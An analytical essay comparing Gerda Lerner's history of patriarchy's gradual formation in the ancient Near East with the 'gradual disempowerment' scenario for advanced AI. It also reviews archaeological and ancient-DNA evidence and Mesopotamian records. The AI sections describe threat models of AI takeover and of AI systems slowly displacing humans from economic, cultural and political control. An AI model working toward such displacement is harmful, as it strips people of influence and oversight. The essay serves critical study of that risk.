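# Lerner's account of patriarchy and the gradual disempowerment scenario for advanced AI

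## Lerner's account, the AI scenario and how to compare them

Patriarchy is a social system in which men hold power over women and children, in the family and in society at large. In *The Creation of Patriarchy*, the American historian Gerda Lerner (1986) argued that this system has a beginning in history, and that people in the ancient Near East built it up over nearly 2,500 years rather than through any single event. Gradual disempowerment, as described by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, is a scenario in which people lose their influence over economies, cultures and states because artificial intelligence replaces them in one role after another, without any coordinated seizure of power.

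In both accounts, a very large group of people loses power slowly, through individually small changes that few of those involved have reason to see as parts of one process. This similarity proves little, and its significance depends on whether Lerner was right about the ancient world, what drives the AI scenario, and what anyone can learn about a future case from a past one.

### Lerner and her definition

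Lerner was a historian of the nineteenth-century United States. She turned to Mesopotamia, the land between the Tigris and the Euphrates, because she believed that women's subordination was older than Western civilisation, so a search of the written record had to begin with the earliest writing, in the fourth millennium BC. She spent eight years on the work. She told her readers that she could not read cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of the Mesopotamian tablets. She relied on specialists who could, found that they had written little about women beyond description, and left the full social history of Mesopotamian women for one of them to write. The book won the American Historical Association's Joan Kelly Prize in 1986, but her readings of particular laws and tablets are second-hand, and a later specialist's correction should outweigh them.

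In its narrow, traditional sense, "patriarchy" means the system of Greek and Roman law in which the male head of a household had absolute legal and economic power over his dependants. Lerner thought this usage distorted history, because male heads of families had dominated their kin long before classical antiquity, and male dominance in the family took new forms in the nineteenth century instead of ending. She therefore defined patriarchy more broadly, as male dominance over women and children that is institutionalized in the family and extended over women in society in general. Under this definition, men hold power in all the important institutions and women lack access to that power, but women can still have rights, influence and property of their own.

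It also allows for a kind of consent. Lerner called the usual form of the system "paternalistic dominance", in which the subordinate side exchanges "submission for protection, unpaid labor for maintenance". She argued that it was rational for a woman with no public power and no independent income to choose a strong protector for herself and her children. She also held that patriarchy "can function only with the cooperation of women". Indoctrination, lack of schooling, economic dependence and coercion secured that cooperation, as did class privileges for women who conformed.

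### The defeat that Lerner expected

Lerner began by looking for the kind of event that Marxist theory had led her to expect. In *Origins of the Family, Private Property, and the State* (1884), Friedrich Engels argued that early clans traced descent through the mother. A man's children belonged to their mother's clan, so when he died his goods went to relatives in his own clan instead of to his children. This hardly mattered while he owned a boat and a few weapons, but men later came to own herds, and then slaves. Rich men wanted their own children to inherit, so they overthrew the rule of descent. Engels wrote that "a simple decree sufficed" to establish that the children of a clan's men would stay in the clan and the children of its women would leave. He regarded this change as the historic defeat of the female sex.

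With that model in mind, Lerner expected to find that a revolutionary overthrow had taken place within a fairly short period. It might have coincided with the rise of private property or, later, with the founding of the archaic states, her term for the early Near Eastern kingdoms built on palace, temple and patriarchal household. In either case, she expected to see it in women's legal and economic position.

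She found no evidence of it. The new states did change power relations among men and between men and women, but patriarchy formed between about 3100 and about 600 BC, at different speeds and times in different Near Eastern societies. Women's position also did not worsen in every respect at once. She writes that in Babylonia in the second millennium BC, men fully controlled women's sexuality while some women had great economic independence, many legal rights and important positions. This evidence made almost no sense to her when she judged it by the usual economic criteria, but it began to make sense once she asked who controlled women's sexuality and childbearing.

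Engels's text is less dramatic than the word "defeat" suggests. He thought the change could happen "without disturbing a single one of the living members of a gens" (a gens is a clan), and he admitted that nobody knew how or when it had happened among the civilised peoples. He believed it was still going on in North America, where he reported that six of eight Missouri tribes counted descent through men and two through women. Lerner disagreed with him partly about speed and partly about cause. Engels thought that private property came first and that men then took control of women to secure heirs. Lerner argued that men appropriated women's sexual and reproductive capacity before private property or class existed, and that this appropriation lay at the root of property. She also objected to his evidence. He had made men the providers of food, whereas women in surviving hunting and gathering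 societies bring in 60 per cent or more of it on average, and he never explained how the herds came to belong to men. Still, she credited him with setting the questions for the next hundred years. If property had caused women's subordination, abolishing property should end it, and much of the later argument was about whether that was so.

Lerner replaced the defeat with a sequence of developments. The archaic state rested on the patriarchal family from the start. Male heads of households depended on the king, and their dominance at home compensated them for this dependence. Conquerors enslaved women before they learned to enslave men. Lawmakers wrote women's sexual subordination into the early codes, and later laws divided women into respectable and not respectable. Women were still respected as priestesses, seers and healers long after they had become subordinate in most of daily life. Then,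 once strong kingship had been established, a dominant male god displaced the powerful goddesses in most Near Eastern societies. Finally, Hebrew monotheism added a covenant between God and men, and Aristotle's philosophy added a theory of women as incomplete human beings. Lerner argued that by then women's subordination looked natural and had therefore become invisible. One question she set out to answer was why it took women some 3,500 years to become conscious of their subordinate position.

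### Two misreadings of the dates

Lerner documented the rise of patriarchy in neighbouring societies of the ancient Near East, where it developed at different speeds, and then followed its ideas into the Hebrew and Greek traditions. Popular summaries sometimes credit her with much broader evidence, from different parts of the world at different times. She would have liked to cover Egypt, among other places, but did not expect to have the years for it. She believed that her hypothesis held universally, but said that one region could not support a general theory of how patriarchy arose, and she asked other scholars to test hers elsewhere.

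The other misreading is to take her dates as the beginning of male dominance. The description of the book on Lerner's website dates the start of the development to the second millennium BC, while Kilmartin, in *Good Old Days*, says she traced men's dominance in public life to "some 6,000 years ago". Lerner's 2,500 years are the time male dominance took to become institutional, in family, law, state and religion. She placed the dominance itself earlier, in the Neolithic, based on a hypothesis about the exchange of women in marriage between kin groups.

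Lerner caused some of the confusion herself. In her concluding chapter she wrote that patriarchy first appeared as the archaic state and that the archaic state emerged in the second millennium BC, about a thousand years after the starting date in her introduction. Aristotle was born more than two centuries after her end date of 600 BC. Her dates are approximate, and no argument should depend on their being accurate to the century.

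The distinction between origin and institution matters more than the exact dates because it limits what Lerner's evidence can show. Laws, contracts and hymns bear on the long institutional phase, where she looked for an overthrow and did not find one. She placed the origin before writing, so something sudden could have happened then without appearing in her written sources.

An initiating event, as the term is used here, is a datable event that puts a system of domination in place and without which the system would not have arisen. A law code has a date, but if it only records what fathers and husbands were already doing, it doesn't qualify, because the system would have existed without it. The spread of farming may have been indispensable, but it took thousands of years and was not an event. An event can be datable even if nobody knows the date, so Engels's decree would qualify if it ever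 happened. The definition is strict because every slow process includes many events, and almost any of them can look like the turning point in hindsight.

### The AI scenario in six claims

An AI takeover, a relatively sudden seizure of control by AI systems acting against human wishes, would be an initiating event in this sense. Much research on catastrophic risk from AI has focused on such events or on deliberate misuse, such as attacks with biological weapons. Kulveit and his five co-authors set out to describe a catastrophe with no initiating event. They posted their paper in January 2025 and published a shorter version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

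The idea had a history. Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), thought a sudden loss of control unlikely and described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, while patterns that expand their own influence come to dominate. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote in 2023 of a "production web", a set of automated companies that competition drives to deal mainly with one another, until nothing in their business gives them a reason to protect human well-being. (Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis of 2024 is a relative, though it ends with a triggering event.) Kulveit and colleagues turned this line of thought into an argument with six steps:

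1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, are fairly well aligned with people at present. "Aligned" here means that they mostly produce what people want, and it does not mean that they are just. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. And the systems need human labour and thought in order to run, which ties them to human interests implicitly.
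3. If the systems come to need people less, both ties loosen, and what the systems produce might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so that misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If misalignment grows, especially in several systems together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they could not feed or protect themselves.

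The argument depends mostly on the implicit tie in the second claim. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, consent or attention. In the paper's example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee thanks to farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest. This works for customers because they have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of United States output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did the work instead, the money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers.

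States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and they need most citizens to obey most laws without being forced. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security service with people, who may refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and "Gradual Disempowerment" cites them as a partial preview of its scenario. Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed its human followers.

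Explicit control depends on implicit control. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers' labor. Protest puts pressure on a government that needs its subjects' cooperation, but less if machines can do the policing. This is why both kinds of control weaken together in the third claim, and why the authors expect elections to continue in form but matter less and less.

Nobody in the scenario has to want this result. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind one that does not. AI systems can be copied for the cost of the computing, and firms pay no payroll tax or minimum wage for them. Young people stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Governments fear falling behind other governments, and they may also like AI officials because they take no bribes and build no power base. Kulveit and colleagues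 distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have lost their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

The evidence for the central link is limited to partial cases, in which some institution came to need some group of people less. The authors concede that implicit alignment is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". One partial case counts against them, since rich states spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they do not need. Defenders of the scenario can reply that the states still depend on pensioners indirectly, because pensioners vote and have children who work and pay taxes. The disagreement is over how much of the decent treatment people get from institutions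 would continue once those people were no longer useful. Someone who thinks this treatment comes mostly from law, habit and moral concern will find the third claim weak however capable AI becomes.

### How the systems are said to weaken one another

The economy, culture and the state ordinarily check each other. Governments regulate markets, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy system would rescue a failing one, partly because the channels between them carry bad influence as well as good. Tobacco companies spent decades using money to win favourable laws and attitudes. AI companies already have a commercial reason to resist some regulation, and companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

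*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a rescue can move a problem instead of solving it. Suppose that AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income. People can buy things again, but the government used to depend on their taxes, which gave it a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. Now its revenue comes from AI and they depend on its payments, so it has gained economic leverage over them and they have lost theirs over it. This shift comes when politics is already under strain for other reasons. The same thing can happen with culture. A state that polices AI-made media to protect its citizens gains great power over what they see and believe. Giving voters more direct control of the state guards against that, but it exposes the state to whatever has gone wrong in the culture.

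Last, companies, ministries and lonely individuals are all tempted to replace people with cheaper and faster substitutes. The systems are therefore likely to weaken together, and none may stay strong enough to rescue the others.

The income example is the strongest part of the argument because each step follows from an identifiable change in who pays whom. It shows that a rescue can backfire, but not that rescues usually do. The tobacco case fits poorly, since governments did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes against the industry's wishes. The paper is also more tentative about the middle of the chain than about the end. Systems "might" drift and "can" aggravate one another, but disempowerment becomes likely if they drift far enough. This forecast is conditional, and the paper does not quantify the condition.

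### Three tests for a historical analogy

The paper's main text does not mention patriarchy. Its historical examples are oil states, the tobacco industry, the Indigenous cultures of North America and the decline of the English landed aristocracy. Any comparison with Lerner is therefore a reconstruction, and it could easily make the scenario look better supported than it is. It is safer to decide first what such a comparison could establish.

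Philosophers find that analogical arguments vary enormously in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, some analogies demonstrate their conclusions. Engineers can work out the stresses in a twisted structure from the flow of water through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Other analogies show only that a conclusion is minimally plausible. On one reading, which some scholars reject, Darwin's comparison of natural selection with the work of animal breeders is near the weak end. He wrote in 1860 that it made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him, and he then tested the hypothesis by asking whether it explained a large number of facts.

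For a historical analogy it is useful to separate three conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim a historical case can support is that a large group can lose its standing without a conquest or a plot. A single well-documented example is enough to show this, and it need not resemble the future case in any other respect. But historians must have the facts right, and the group must really have lost its standing in this way. Even a sound example doesn't establish how likely such a loss is.

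A bolder conclusion is that the same mechanism is at work in both cases. The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from a two-part principle of the philosopher Mary Hesse. In the known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the analogy projects onto the other case. In the other case, there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate. The fact that two historical processes were both slow, uneven and unplanned therefore does not support this conclusion unless at least one of those features helped produce the result. Anyone proposing a shared mechanism has to describe it specifically enough that it could be wrong, then look for it in both cases. Paul Bartha, whose book *By Parallel Reasoning* is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also treats the connection between the properties as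 central. Two careful people can still apply this test and disagree. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* argues that words such as "essential" and "critical" remain ambiguous in Bartha's account and that he gives no rule for combining his criteria.

The boldest conclusion is that the outcome is likely. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. A comparison may supply a good vocabulary for something new without supporting a forecast about it. A forecast requires knowing how often the outcome followed among all the cases in which the conditions held. One case cannot show this, especially if it was chosen because the outcome followed. Cases that influenced one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. A shared mechanism helps, but it must also be strong enough to overcome whatever opposes it in the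 new setting. Examples of slow subordination are easy to find in history, but the count must also include societies where the same conditions held and no such subordination followed, which are harder to find.

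## Marriage exchange and capture before writing

Lerner's account of how male dominance began is about people who left no written records. She offered it as one possible model among many, expected that male dominance had developed differently even among communities within the ancient Near East, and thought nobody would ever know what had really happened. The account still matters because her dispute with Engels over whether property came before male dominance is about this period.

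### How men came to exchange women

The hypothesis starts with a division of labour that suited both sexes. Human infants are helpless for years, and in the Stone Age a baby without its mother's milk and warmth died. Adults also died young. The anthropologist Lawrence Angel studied 222 adult skeletons from Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic (early farming) settlement in what is now Turkey, and put the average lifespan at 34.3 years for men and 29.8 for women. A woman needed several pregnancies for two children to reach adulthood, so she spent most of her adult life pregnant or nursing. Lerner argued that women therefore chose work they could combine with caring for small children, and that groups which risked their young women in war or big-game hunting tended to die out. She attributed the division to nursing rather than men's strength, and accepted a biological explanation only for the earliest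 stage. Women gathered most of the food and knew the plants, so the division did not make them inferior, and Lerner supposed that a woman in such a society could easily have felt superior to a man.

Farming made children more valuable. An extra child could be a burden to foragers, but farmers could put children to work and build up a surplus. A group with more women could have more children, so women became worth acquiring.

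The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss introduced the idea that groups acquired women through marriage. He interpreted the incest taboo as a rule that a man must give his daughter or sister to another group, which turns possible enemies into allies. On this view, marriage is a transaction between two groups of men, and the woman is its object even when the men consider her feelings. Here, "the exchange of women" means that kin groups give women in marriage and men set the terms.

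Lerner accepted that the practice existed but found the explanation incomplete. She asked why groups exchanged women rather than men, and why women would agree. Part of her answer was that a man sent to live among strangers might attack them, or escape and come back with warriors, while a woman could be coerced, probably by rape, and would stay loyal to her children and their kin once she had them. Perhaps groups had at first exchanged children of both sexes, and those that received more girls grew faster. Lerner also took up the sociologist Elise Boulding's suggestion that women negotiated these marriages themselves and gained influence from knowing two cultures, which would mean that women helped to build the practice that later confined them.

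Claude Meillassoux, another French anthropologist, proposed a sequence leading from the capture of women to elders' control of marriage. Small gardening communities needed a balance of the sexes, which deaths in childbirth could easily upset. They raided their neighbours for women, the raids led to constant war, and the men protected the women they captured as possessions. Cereal farming then strengthened the older men. Each season's workers lived on food and seed left by earlier workers, so the community had to stay together over time. The elders, who carried the knowledge of farming from one season to the next, came to control food and marriage, and young men had to work for them to get wives.

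The Danish anthropologist Peter Aaby argued that women's fertility was the first thing worth seizing. Anyone could make Neolithic tools, and land was plentiful. But when bad luck with births threatened a group's survival, it needed more people who could bear children, which captured men could not do. Lerner found this persuasive. She wrote that the bride prices, sale prices and children men gained from controlling women might well be "the first accumulation of private property". In her view, men had turned women's sexuality and reproductive capacity into a commodity, but not women themselves.

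None of this required a plan, and Lerner thought the consequences surprised men as well as women, much as the founders of industrialisation had not expected pollution. By the time anyone could have understood the process, it was too late for women to stop it.

### How little evidence Lerner had

Aaby himself described two cases that complicate the link between farming and the control of women. Some Australian hunting peoples controlled women without farming, so farming cannot have been necessary. The Iroquois of north-eastern America grew crops, but in Aaby's view men there neither dominated women nor treated them as commodities, so farming was not sufficient either. He answered that a community in a favourable environment can keep its numbers in balance without bringing in women from outside. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes demographic crisis the decisive cause, and there is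 no record of those crises.

Evidence from living societies only loosely supported Lerner's account. Women dominated cultivation in 41 per cent of a sample of 515 gardening societies, yet most gardening societies that anthropologists have studied trace descent through the father. Growing the food evidently did not give women control of kinship. Lerner also admitted that reasoning from today's foragers to the fifth millennium BC was as speculative as reasoning from myths.

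The remaining evidence was archaeological, and the most important site was Çatalhöyük. Its excavator, James Mellaart, saw a town of 6,000 to 8,000 people with similar houses and no palace, and he believed that women had created its religion and held high status. Part of his evidence was that only 11 of some 400 burials contained bones coloured with red ochre, and many of those 11 were women. Lerner noticed that 136 of the 222 adult skeletons were female, so the ochre burials might simply reflect the larger number of women buried there. She also doubted Mellaart's claim that women hunted, because the wall paintings show crowds of men around the animals but only two women. She thought it probable that husbands moved in with their wives' families, and she saw solid evidence of some alternative to patriarchy, though not of rule by women.

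Lerner was less careful about how the town ended. Its people left around 5700 BC for unknown reasons. She suggested either a military defeat or a failure to adapt to a changing environment, and said that either would confirm that relatively equal communities do not survive. But a drought would not confirm this. She needed such a case because part of her argument, following Aaby, was that societies that controlled women's fertility outgrew those that did not, but she had no example of an equal community that lost to a patriarchal neighbour for that reason.

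### Rival explanations

Evolutionary accounts place the beginning of patriarchy long before farming. *On the origins of women's oppression*, published in Links, summarizes these accounts critically: women can bear few children, so men compete for them, larger and more aggressive men win, women look for high-status husbands, and war starts as a contest over women. The best evidence for such an early date comes from the ethnography that Lerner used. She knew of no society in which women as a group made decisions for men, set the rules of sexual conduct or controlled marriage exchange, and she wrote that women in every foraging society were subordinate in some respect. If that is true of peoples who never farmed, farming seems to have come late in the history of patriarchy.

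The historian Stephanie Coontz and the anthropologist Peta Henderson disputed the biological argument in a 1986 introduction, republished online as *"Explanations" of Male Dominance* (2017). Writers seeking a primate model for human patriarchy had favoured savannah baboons, whose males are twice the size of females and keep a strict hierarchy, but those baboons lived in crowded game parks. Forest baboons seldom fight, and adult females decide when and where the troop moves. Hormone levels may also result from rank instead of causing it. When researchers put low-ranking monkeys among animals they could safely bully, the monkeys' testosterone rose, then fell again when they returned to their old group.

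Few primatologists would now agree with Coontz and Henderson that chimpanzees show very little male dominance. They also object, more convincingly, to the circular reasoning of calling an institution adaptive because it survived and then explaining its survival by saying it was adaptive. They aimed this objection at sociobiologists, but it also applies to Lerner's claim that societies which controlled women's fertility prevailed. The evidence against a fixed male nature still leaves room for a moderate evolutionary account, in which men had some early advantage that certain societies restrained and others wrote into law. Lerner's long institutional phase is compatible with that account.

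The best-known rival account dates the origin of patriarchy to about five thousand years ago, a figure that Eller (2001), in *The Myth of Matriarchal Prehistory*, recalls from a T-shirt advertisement. The archaeologist Marija Gimbutas linked a date of this kind to an invasion. She held that the farmers of Neolithic "Old Europe" traced descent through women and lived peacefully until herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea overran them. Genetics has since strengthened part of her case. Raihan, reviewing Angela Saini's *The Patriarchs* in *Contingent and Structural Roots of Patriarchy*, reports that DNA shows a westward migration from the steppe, mostly by men. They came from a male-centred society that celebrated violence, and may have been younger sons with no inheritance who went looking for land and women. Their arrival could have started patriarchy in the places they reached.

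Saini, a science journalist, doubts it. She points to German graves from the middle of the third millennium BC in which women's burials show no sign that they had lower status than men, and concludes that patriarchal norms must have taken thousands of years to take hold. The graves are weak evidence, since a family could honour a woman at her burial even if she had no authority over it while she was alive. A better objection is that a migration into Europe cannot explain patriarchy in Mesopotamia, where the written record of the patriarchal household begins at about the same time.

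Saini argues that there were many patriarchies, each shaped by local conditions and constantly renewed because people resisted. She gives states a large part in this because they wanted women to have children and men to fight, and they enforced those roles. In Raihan's summary, Athens kept wives dependent, while Sparta expected mothers to raise sons for its defence. Saini also describes the Nairs of Kerala in southern India, a powerful caste-based community organised around a senior woman. Women stayed in the home they were born in, could have several partners, and raised their children with help from their brothers. The Nairs also had private property, which is a difficulty for Engels. Raihan complains that Saini neglects class and women's unpaid work. A historian might add that "local conditions" can explain any outcome, and that Saini argues against a single explanation much better than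 she explains why so many societies became patriarchal.

Coontz and Henderson's own theory, in a later chapter of the same 1986 volume, tries to explain why. It concerns patrilocal residence, where a couple lives with the husband's kin. (In matrilocal residence they live with the wife's.) According to Hunter's *The Origins of Patriarchy* (1988), they argued that whoever moves at marriage loses direct control over the property of the family left behind and becomes "a producer but non-owner" in someone else's household. Patrilocal families could also channel the labour and prestige of incoming wives into one local line of men, so some lines gained an advantage over others and ranks appeared. Like Lerner's account, the theory places control of women before private property and class, but it requires only a residence rule, without raids or a shortage of women. It is also the easiest of these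 ideas to test, because people who move at marriage leave traces in cemeteries.

### The evidence from ancient DNA

Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children. If sons stayed in a village and wives came from elsewhere, the men in its cemetery should be closely related and carry few kinds of Y chromosome, while the women should be mostly unrelated and carry many kinds of mitochondrial DNA. Isotopes in teeth and bones can also show who grew up somewhere else.

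Geneticists have found this pattern at sites in every part of Europe, from about 6200 to 1200 BC. Where they also measured isotopes, most of the outsiders were women. Many geneticists concluded that these societies were patrilocal and also patrilineal, meaning that a child belonged to the father's lineage or clan. Guyon, Heyer and Chaix (2025), in *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?*, asked whether the evidence supports patrilineal descent. The alternative is bilateral descent, the usual system in Europe today, in which people count kin on both sides and have no clans.

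Researchers simulated a population of 1,500 people in five villages under different rules of descent and residence. In the main patrilocal version, half the women moved to another village in each generation and the men stayed at home. The program sampled the cemeteries after 100 generations, and the team ran each scenario 100 times. Patrilocal villages produced much the same cemeteries with or without clans, provided that clans buried wives beside their husbands. In both cases, men were more closely related than women. No other simulated system gave that result, and the pattern mostly held when the team changed the number of villages, population size and rate of movement. Most of the European sites therefore fit patrilocal residence, but they are not evidence of patrilineal descent.

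A strict clan system should also reduce the diversity of Y chromosomes across a whole village. If high-ranking clans have more children and pass their rank to their sons, their Y chromosomes crowd out the others. But this loss of diversity lasts long after the clan system ends. In the simulation, 100 generations of bilateral descent (about 2,500 years) followed a strict patrilineal period, and the effective number of male ancestors was still almost nine times smaller than at the start. A low number may therefore reflect the customs of people who lived thousands of years before those in the graves.

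Guyon and colleagues recommend following Y chromosomes through time instead. In the Corded Ware culture of Bohemia, which carried steppe ancestry, one type of Y chromosome spread rapidly over about 500 years. This is the best genetic support in their paper for something like Gimbutas's conquest, although the spread took about twenty generations. The early farmers of central Europe do not generally show such a sharp loss of male lines. But they were often patrilocal thousands of years before the steppe migration, so the herders cannot have introduced the custom of wives moving to their husbands' villages, though they might have added ranked clans to it.

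In Iron Age Britain, by contrast, men probably moved to live with their wives' families. *Continental influx and pervasive matrilocality in Iron Age Britain* (2025) analysed 57 genomes from burial sites of the Durotriges, a people of southern England in the last centuries before the Roman conquest. Most of the people buried there belonged to an extended family centred on a single maternal line. Those unrelated to the family were mainly men, who had presumably come from elsewhere. Durotrigian women often had rich grave goods, and Roman writers remarked on the power of Celtic women. British Iron Age cemeteries had unusually low mitochondrial diversity compared with European sites spanning six thousand years, so the Durotriges were probably not the only matrilocal people on the island.

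This is a problem for Lerner's statement that there was no evidence anywhere of a society changing from descent through fathers to descent through mothers. Geneticists have interpreted an early Neolithic tomb at Hazleton North, also in southern England, as patrilineal and patrilocal. If they are right at least about residence, people in that region buried their dead by patrilocal rules in one period and by matrilocal rules several thousand years later. This is not a strict counterexample, because residence is not descent and the population had changed in between. But it casts doubt on a one-way shift from mothers' kin to fathers' kin. Cveček, Raghavan and Bickle (2026), in *Kinship Trouble*, reject such a shift for European prehistory as a whole and argue that communities with different rules existed side by side.

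The genetic evidence on kinship at Çatalhöyük has changed quickly. *Ancient Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal the Absence of Maternal Kinship in the Burials* (Chyleński, Ehler and colleagues, 2019) reported that people buried together were not related through their mothers. *Variable kinship patterns in Neolithic Anatolia revealed by ancient genomes* (Yaka, Mapelli and colleagues, 2021) then described burial customs that differed between communities. Newer work discussed by Cveček and colleagues does find relatedness through the maternal line and uses the term "female lineages". That would support Lerner's guess that husbands moved in with their wives' families. Cveček and colleagues object to the word "lineages" because a lineage is a group that people recognise, and genetic data cannot show which groups they recognised.

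### Descent, residence and power

Even from a perfect family tree, we could infer little about who held authority. Cveček and colleagues point out that societies with the same rules of descent or residence can differ considerably in how they treat men and women. In many matrilineal societies, a woman's brother or uncle makes the decisions about property and family, so men can hold authority even where inheritance passes through women. Women can also hold economic power in a patriarchal community. Lerner mentions the Jewish towns of eastern Europe around 1900, where women ran businesses and controlled the household's money, while male scholars received the highest honour.

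Scholars have disagreed for decades about how much power Iroquois women had, though they agree on the main facts. Women controlled the distribution of food and could divorce freely, and Raihan adds that they could veto wars. Only men became chiefs. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock called this a matriarchy, and others called it power without authority. Scholars disagree even though people could observe the Iroquois and talk to them, so evidence from a cemetery will not settle the same question for the Neolithic.

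Burials and ancient DNA are least able to test Lerner's central idea, the exchange of women, which requires that men set the terms. A woman buried far from her birthplace might have been captured in a raid, given away by her father, or married by an agreement that her mother had negotiated, and her bones and genes would look the same in every case. The European evidence shows that wives moved in many early farming communities, which removes one possible objection to Lerner and to Coontz and Henderson. It does not show that the women lost standing by moving. Ancient DNA studies also include too many members of elites, who may have married by their own rules, and they miss kin by adoption.

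### Separate origins and the missing event

Lerner thought that societies in different parts of the world began exchanging women at different times, with similar causes and results. Her Near Eastern evidence cannot show whether male dominance arose independently in several regions or spread from a few, because the societies she studied there were in contact with one another.

The Australian hunters are more useful evidence because, if they controlled women before Europeans arrived, they are very unlikely to have learned it from Near Eastern farmers. Either they developed the practice themselves or, as the evolutionary account holds, it is old enough for both populations to have inherited it. Guyon and colleagues cite studies of living people's Y chromosomes which suggest that strict patrilineal groups existed in several parts of the world about 5,000 years ago. This is consistent with separate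 development, though patrilineal groups alone do not amount to patriarchy in Lerner's sense. Ancient DNA cannot add much on this question because most of it comes from Europe and western Asia.

The spread of patriarchy is easier to document than its origins, at least for recent centuries. British officials in nineteenth-century Kerala thought the Nair household uncivilised and passed laws that gave power to its eldest men. According to Raihan, Saini finds similar pressure from missionaries, and from European traders in North America who displaced crafts that women had dominated. Because Europeans spread some of it, the present extent of patriarchy is poor evidence that it began independently in many places. It still seems more likely that patriarchy had more than one origin, but the evidence is thin.

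The absence of a founding event partly reflects the archaeological evidence and partly reflects gaps in it. A single defeat of women across all of Europe or the Near East is hard to reconcile with that evidence, because no one date would fit. Patrilocal communities appear in Europe before 6000 BC, steppe herders arrive about three thousand years later, and matrilocal communities flourish in Britain after both.

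A sudden change remains possible in any one community. Two French contributors to Coontz and Henderson's volume, N. Chevillard and S. Leconte, proposed that men had violently overthrown matrilineal societies in a few small groups. Hunter found that their only evidence was myths, which they took literally. But a village could have changed its marriage rules after one raid without leaving traces an archaeologist would recognise. Abrupt changes do show up where sampling is dense enough. Among the Avars of the Carpathian basin, one male line replaced another within a few generations in the seventh and eighth centuries AD. Hardly any Neolithic communities have such a detailed record. Hunter also found Lerner's whole sequence too neat. In Greece, long periods without writing separate the Bronze Age, Homeric society and classical Athens, so a historian who treats them as one continuous development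 is guessing at what happened in between.

Prehistory is therefore too poorly documented to support even the most modest analogy with AI. Gradual subordination remains a plausible account of how male dominance began, and local violence may have been part of it. Better evidence comes from Mesopotamia, where scribes recorded sales, debts and marriages.

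## Slavery, debt and marriage law in Mesopotamia

Lerner begins her reading of the written record at the courts of Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, where some royal women of the third millennium BC had considerable power. According to Hunter's summary, they owned property, brought lawsuits, took part in business and composed poetry and love songs. Kings also used their wives as deputies, whom Lerner called "stand-in" wives.

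A wife who acted as her husband's deputy got her power from him. Lerner held that to keep it she had, at a minimum, to satisfy him sexually and bear his children, and that a wife who failed soon lost her privileges and was replaced. Royal families also exchanged women by marrying them to other rulers to seal alliances. Male officials depended on a king's favour too, and could lose it. Lerner suggested comparing each woman with her brother, who might depend on the same king but whose position did not normally depend on sexual service.

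These queens are not evidence that women fell from an earlier independence. They already owed their position to men, centuries before Hammurabi's laws.

### Captive women

Lerner thought slavery required surplus food, a way of controlling prisoners, and some visible or imagined difference between slaves and owners. Captured soldiers were hard to control. Lerner quotes the Assyriologist I. M. Diakonoff, who calculated that captive warriors working in the fields would need about twice as many armed guards, because their copper hoes were much like the copper hatchets that soldiers carried. Victors therefore tended to kill the men and keep the women and children. A woman whose male relatives were dead and whose town was in ruins had nobody to rescue her, and if she had children she would put up with a great deal to keep them alive.

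The sociologist Orlando Patterson described slavery as a substitute for violent death, one that cut people off from their kin and dishonoured them. Lerner accepted this, but complained that Patterson wrote of the slave as "he" and so missed both the earlier enslavement of women and the role of rape in it. Rape dishonoured the captive woman and humiliated the men who had failed to protect her.

From this she concluded that women were the first slaves, and that men learned to enslave strangers by first dominating the women of their own group.

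There is good evidence that captors treated men and women differently. On a monument of about 2500 BC, Eannatum, the ruler of the Sumerian city of Lagash, described heaping up thousands of enemy corpses. Two administrative texts from the third dynasty of Ur, written five months apart in the twenty-first century BC, deal with captive women and children. In the first, officials issued rations to 121 women, 23 of them sick, and recorded another 46 as dead. The second lists only 49 women. The prisoners received the same rations as serfs, so Lerner suspected that a brutal journey or a breakdown in food supplies had killed them. (Her count of living children rises from five to ten, so the two lists may not cover exactly the same people.)

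Male captives also appear early. A text from before the Sargonic dynasty, which began around 2330 BC, concerns twelve blinded men from Elam, in what is now Iran. King Shu-Sin of Ur settled captured men in a frontier town. Women seem to have outnumbered men among the enslaved, but these texts do not document a period in which only women were slaves. There is less support for Lerner's second conclusion, that men "must have observed" how vulnerable women were without male kin and learned from it. They may have, but they could instead have got the idea of permanent control from keeping livestock or from their authority over children, and the texts do not show which.

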